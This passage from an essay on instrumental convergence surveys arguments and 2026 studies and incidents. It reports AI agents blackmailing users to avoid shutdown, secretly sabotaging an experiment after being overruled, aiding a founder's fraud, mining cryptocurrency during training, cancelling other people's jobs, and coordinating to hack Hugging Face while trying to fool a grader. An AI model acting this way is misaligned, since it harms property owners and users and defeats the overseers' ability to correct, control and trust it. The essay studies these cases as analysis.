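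How people treat AIs could also affect whether the two sides fight. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI might exist in a world where people keep replacing AIs with better models, take everything they produce and frustrate most of their goals. Even a moderate desire for power would be more dangerous there than in a world where the AI could get much of what it wanted peacefully. This supports some of what Salib and Goldstein propose, but only for an AI whose goals people can partly satisfy.

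### Several unaligned agents

The discussion so far has assumed only two sides. There might instead be many powerful agents with different goals, such as calculating pi or making paperclips, that all need the same matter and energy.

Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion assumes a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rival, and he allows that rivals of similar power could change the conclusion. In a footnote, he suggests that a superintelligence might suspect it was in a simulation created by another superintelligence, and that its behaviour could depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in.

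The possibility of rivals makes it harder to predict how much an agent would take, but it doesn't necessarily make people safer. An agent might avoid seizing a power station because a rival would retaliate, or it might seize the station to stop a rival from taking it first.

Dung suggested to Cappelen and colleagues that people might survive if there were many superintelligences and the aligned ones kept the others in check. In reply, they describe a simple model in which all the AIs bargain peacefully and people end up with roughly the share of resources that belongs to aligned AIs. If, say, 30% of the AIs were aligned, people would get about 30% of the resources. If there were only one superintelligence, with a 30% chance of being aligned, people would have a 30% chance of getting everything and a 70% chance of getting nothing, which most people would consider much worse.

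Cappelen and colleagues mention several ways this result could fail. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily despite the aligned ones, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe also made them less capable. If none of the AIs is aligned, people get nothing in the model, because no AI bargains for them.

People would then have to make themselves useful to one agent against another. Suppose the stronger alliance always wins, and two agents have 49% and 48% of the total strength while people have 3%. Any two of the three can defeat the third, so each agent has a reason to want people on its side. If the figures are 60%, 38% and 2%, the strongest agent can win alone, and people have nothing to offer either agent.

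Even in the first case, the two agents could join forces and divide up what people own. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the eighteenth century, but in 1772 they eased the tension between them by each taking part of Poland. Two more partitions followed, and by 1795 no Polish state was left.

AIs might find this kind of alliance easier to form than one that includes people. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. Bostrom similarly suggests that agents able to change their own goals openly could do so to enforce deals with one another. Two such agents could each prove that they would honour an agreement to divide the Earth, while people could only promise to. AIs would have less need of people as allies if they were better at avoiding war among themselves.

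Humans could also face fewer rivals than the number of AIs suggests. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals would act as one agent if they could coordinate. Goldstein describes how AIs with different goals might also gradually learn to act together. They could begin by striking against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research, and eventually raise taxes and pay for their own police.

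People would be safer if the agents needed property rules to trade with one another, because an agent that robbed people might make the others wonder whether it would rob them next. Salib and Goldstein observe that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which have no vote, and that few governments tax such outsiders so heavily that their rights become worthless, because everyone would lose the benefits of trading with them. But property rules among the agents would protect people only if the agents saw robbing a person as a sign that they might rob each other. People don't make that connection with other animals, and don't expect a neighbour who takes honey from a beehive to steal from them too.

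## What AI agents have done when resources were at stake

Some AI systems have taken computing power, logins and access that belonged to other people, though none has been in a position to divide up the Earth. These cases support steps 3, 4 and 5 of the argument only if the agent took the resource because it would help with another goal, and if agents with quite different goals tend to do the same.

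An ideal experiment might give three copies of a model different jobs, such as planning a vaccination campaign, selling shoes and cataloguing birds, and give each a chance to use a colleague's computers without permission. If instrumental convergence describes these agents, all three should be inclined to use the computers when they work but not when they are broken. An agent acting out of habit might use them whether or not they worked.

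An agent's goal also matters. An agent that blackmails an engineer to avoid shutdown is protecting itself, and one that steals the answers to a test is cheating. Either may take resources to do this, but neither has to want more than it needs to survive or to pass the test.

### Changing one thing at a time

The closest thing to this experiment is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It put 23 language models into 11 simulated workplaces, each of which gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends scrapping the model. In two variants, the message instead recommends cancelling the model's upgrade or its wider rollout. A model that hides the message is protecting its survival, its abilities or its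 reach.

The researchers varied 12 features of these workplaces independently and collected 628,653 samples. Six of the features, such as whether anyone will review the agent's actions, should matter to an agent that plans ahead to get what it wants. The other six had less to do with planning and included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and direct instructions to behave well. Each group accounted for about half of the variation in misbehaviour that the researchers could explain. The planning features didn't become clearly more or less important in more capable models.

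Models misbehaved more when their instructions gave them a goal, and when their values conflicted with those of the people around them. When these features had a clear effect, they increased misbehavior 92% of the time. However, the study only compared having a stated goal with having none, so it doesn't show whether models with different goals, such as selling shoes and cataloguing birds, would hide the same message.

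One result counts against step 4, the claim that agents would pursue resources on a large scale. The researchers varied whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, and this made little difference to the models' behaviour. An agent that acts for the sake of results should avoid acts that can't work, just as Bostrom's pi agent left the data centre alone when its chance of success was too low. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models were responding to the more striking parts of the story rather than to consequences. They add that the clues about whether an act would work were often subtle, while the scenarios sometimes discussed threats and conflicts for several paragraphs. The models may have missed the clues.

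In another workplace test, an employee asks an email assistant to write to colleagues opposing an urgent purchase of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. A model that fails to send the email can look like it is seeking more chips even when it has another reason. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless the scenario contained a conflict of goals. When it did, they often asked the employee to clarify the request first, which the researchers think may have been harmless caution in a tense situation.

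Misbehaviour was also rare. The first versions of the tests typically produced none, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. This can make an irrelevant detail look like a cause. If researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then removing the threat will probably make misbehaviour less common even if the threat was irrelevant, because they chose all the other details to suit the first version. The researchers reduced this problem by testing each change on random combinations of features, but they still don't know how well their results apply to ordinary use.

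### Blackmail, sabotage and fraud

The best-known tests of this kind are about survival. In experiments that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran in 2025 and revisit in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), models from several companies blackmailed a user who was about to shut them down. Järviniemi and colleagues note that both threats to the model and goal conflicts made harmful acts more common in those experiments. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing the blackmail, which suggests that training can change how a model responds to such a threat, at least in scenarios developers know about.

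None of the four new scenarios is mainly about a model gathering resources for itself. In one, a model works at a fictional AI laboratory that plans an experiment to remove another model's ability to reflect on itself. The model has objected, but the project's leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the 11 other models, one hid its interference once, and the other ten never did in 200 runs. Several interfered openly.

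The sabotage looks more like defending a value than acquiring a means to another goal. It also varied greatly between models in the same situation. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and because they had refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini.

In another scenario, a fictional founder is closing his startup and has quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading figure for how much money was left, explained away the difference when one of them asked, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it warned the investors without telling the founder.

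In the first run, the investors could lose money even though the model wasn't pursuing it. An agent can therefore help take people's resources just by being too compliant. This is dangerous, but it isn't evidence for instrumental convergence, because the motive came from the founder.

### Mining cryptocurrency during training

One agent took a more general resource outside any staged test. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model that writes and runs code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious activity coming from the servers used to train it. The training team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

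The agent had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, performing calculations in return for digital money. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them. The mining took computing power away from the training and raised the team's costs.

The mining appears to fit the theory well, but it may not have been instrumental, that is, a means to something the agent wanted. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, and the agent went after them without instructions and at someone else's expense. *Let It Flow* calls such events "instrumental side effects" of the training, but a side effect needn't serve any purpose. If the mining was instrumental, the agent must have had some use for the coins, and it is hard to see how coins would help it finish a programming exercise.

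The agent might instead have been imitating the many written accounts of intruders who take over servers to mine cryptocurrency, and training by trial and error encourages a model to try many things. In its account of the incident, the team quotes none of the agent's reasoning and classifies the misbehaviour by type of risk rather than by what the agent was trying to achieve. It would help to know whether the agent mined more often when its task gave it a use for money. Without that information, the incident is good evidence that agents can divert resources unprompted, but only weak evidence about why they do it.

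### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators know much more about the reasoning of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including what the agents wrote while thinking.

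OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, they found a place where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

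Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed a grader would check how they had got the text, so they spent days trying to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the text.

Some of the agents searched for exposed Hugging Face logins because they thought private data there might contain clues, and one agent found some that worked. Agents then tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets. A few received it, but others got no reply or had no way to request the data they were looking for. After one agent found a way into the company's systems, others joined in, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

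METR had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| What the agent hoped to get | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or logins that agents could share | 66 |
| Anything useful it might come across | 44 |
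| Help for other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and another 30% seemed to be looking for solutions or records, so the attack was mostly an attempt to cheat. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

Resources were still useful to the agents for cheating. The agents used computers rented by another company's customer because these gave them freer access to the internet. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. One agent reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to its whole community of peers. Agents often had only a vague idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something useful.

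Few agents seemed determined to survive. Many volunteered for risky experiments that could end their own run or make them fail their task, so that others could learn from the result. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath". Agents that took such risks often believed they had already ruined their own chances and so had little to lose. At least one agent weighed consequences much as expected utility theory describes. It gave up an experiment that it estimated would help in less than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%.

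### Two readings of the attack

One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack resembles the argument about resources on a small scale. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it had something they thought they could use, not because they had anything against it. Some asked for access, but only after looking for other people's logins, and hundreds joined in once there was a way to break in.

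They also knew they were going beyond their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Scruples sometimes affected the details. One agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it thought this would be manipulative, and another avoided deleting or restarting machines. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did.

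The attack also suggests that an agent with a limited goal can do a lot of damage if it misjudges how much it needs. These agents' goal was to pass one test, and they already had all they needed to pass. They kept looking because they weren't sure it was enough, rather like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. This makes Sharadin's point that someone who wants a stick of gum has no use for a million dollars less reassuring.

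Others think the theory gets too much credit. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), the online name of Cooper, who wrote *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects to its use in the Hugging Face case, among others. Arepo groups instrumental convergence with other sweeping predictions that people made before there was any evidence, and says such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also argues that its definitions are so vague that it may never have predicted anything definite, and that on the best interpretation it predicts AI behaviour poorly. Arepo wants to replace it with a framework better supported by evidence.

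If the agents had fought to stay running, people would have cited this as the survival instinct that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. When agents volunteered to give up their runs instead, a defender of instrumental convergence could say that this also made sense, because their own chances were gone and copies of them would benefit. That may be right, but a theory that fits both outcomes can't tell us which to expect. To predict what the agents would do, we would first have to know whether each one wanted to pass its own task or wanted all of them to pass. The transcripts suggest a mixture, including a general inclination to help peers that instrumental convergence doesn't explain.

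The philosopher Maarten Boudry sees no evidence that the attacker cared about its own existence apart from the task, or that it resisted once people discovered the attack, which he says ended when Hugging Face's security team stepped in. The first point fits the transcripts fairly well. The second is weaker than it sounds, because most of the agents never had a chance to resist. According to METR, a large share of them, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Some of those waited or told the others that their logins had stopped working, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

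A more serious problem for the alarmed reading is that the agents' goals were so alike. They all wanted to pass the same test, and they were copies of a few models with similar training. It is still striking that hundreds of them wanted the same logins and the same information, even though they had different programs to break into. But we can't conclude from this that agents with very different goals would want the same things.

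The attack is therefore strong evidence that current agents will take other people's property during an ordinary task, but much weaker evidence that agents with almost any final goal would do so. The first finding alone is cause for concern when deciding whether to give such agents more freedom.

### Habits that look like plans

Some supporters of instrumental convergence say that it is a fact about which plans work, so it holds whatever an AI's psychology is like. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that predicting a bad outcome requires some view of how AIs choose among plans. Seizing a data centre may be an excellent way to calculate pi, but an AI may never consider it, or may consider it and decide against it.

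An AI might also seek power without any good reason. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Brad Taylor (2026) argues that training can directly give models a tendency to seek power, either by rewarding power-seeking or by leading a model to adopt a character that seeks power. Current models can also be very good at a well-defined task such as hacking but poor at judging whether it serves a wider plan, so a model might carry out a dangerous step of a plan that has no chance of success.

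A mild version of this appeared in the experiment with keys, where a small OpenAI model went out of its way to collect keys that opened nothing. Keys are usually worth having, so a model can learn to collect them and keep doing so even when they are useless. The mining may have been similar. A habit like this is easier to correct than a settled aim, because the agent has no reason to defend it, though it is harder to deter. Guards protected the valley from the pi agent because it calculated that an attack would use too much energy, but they wouldn't deter an agent that attacked without calculating.

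None of these agents was a superintelligence, which limits what both sides can infer. Clumsy power-seeking may disappear as models get better at judging what works, but so may good behaviour if a model behaves well only because, like the pi agent in the data-centre example, it has no realistic chance of gaining by doing otherwise.

### Ordinary goals and a shared budget

Agents can also compete for resources when nobody has given them a strange goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied several people each sending an agent to use the same limited resource, and compared this with a single agent serving everyone. The study used five models and 77 scenarios. Results were worse in all four simulated settings when each person had a separate agent.

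In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Some jobs matter much more than others, so the best plan is to run those and drop the rest. When one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 served all the researchers, it achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. When each researcher had a separate copy, the copies achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

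Some agents took resources from each other. The OpenAI and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank another person's jobs without agreement, averaging about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed some of the budget for more valuable work. A higher overall score doesn't help the researcher whose job was cancelled, and a developer who rewarded only that score could end up teaching agents to take resources from each other.

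Agents more often failed by doing too little. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, a clinic had no free appointments, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. Opus 5 agents often offered urgent patients a later day instead. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some patients didn't get an appointment in time. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent eventually had all the facts.

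These agents hardly resemble Omohundro's chess robot, which seeks more resources whenever they would help it win. Every researcher's agent had a use for the shared budget, as step 3 predicts, but most agents in the largest Sonnet teams never tried to claim any of it. This is the gap between steps 3 and 4 that Thorstad and Gallow pointed out, since an agent doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful for its task.

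Similar agents can also get in each other's way without taking anything. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a GPT model chose between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same travel tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

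Simple changes can often reduce this kind of ordinary rivalry. Paliskara and colleagues improved the computing teams' results by adding an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others. At the clinic, three extra instructions, including one to give urgent patients same-day appointments, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 71% to 95%. A single agent without those instructions achieved 84%. These changes worked because the agents were willing to follow instructions and give way to one another. Bostrom's pi agent would do so only while it helped the agent compute more digits of pi.
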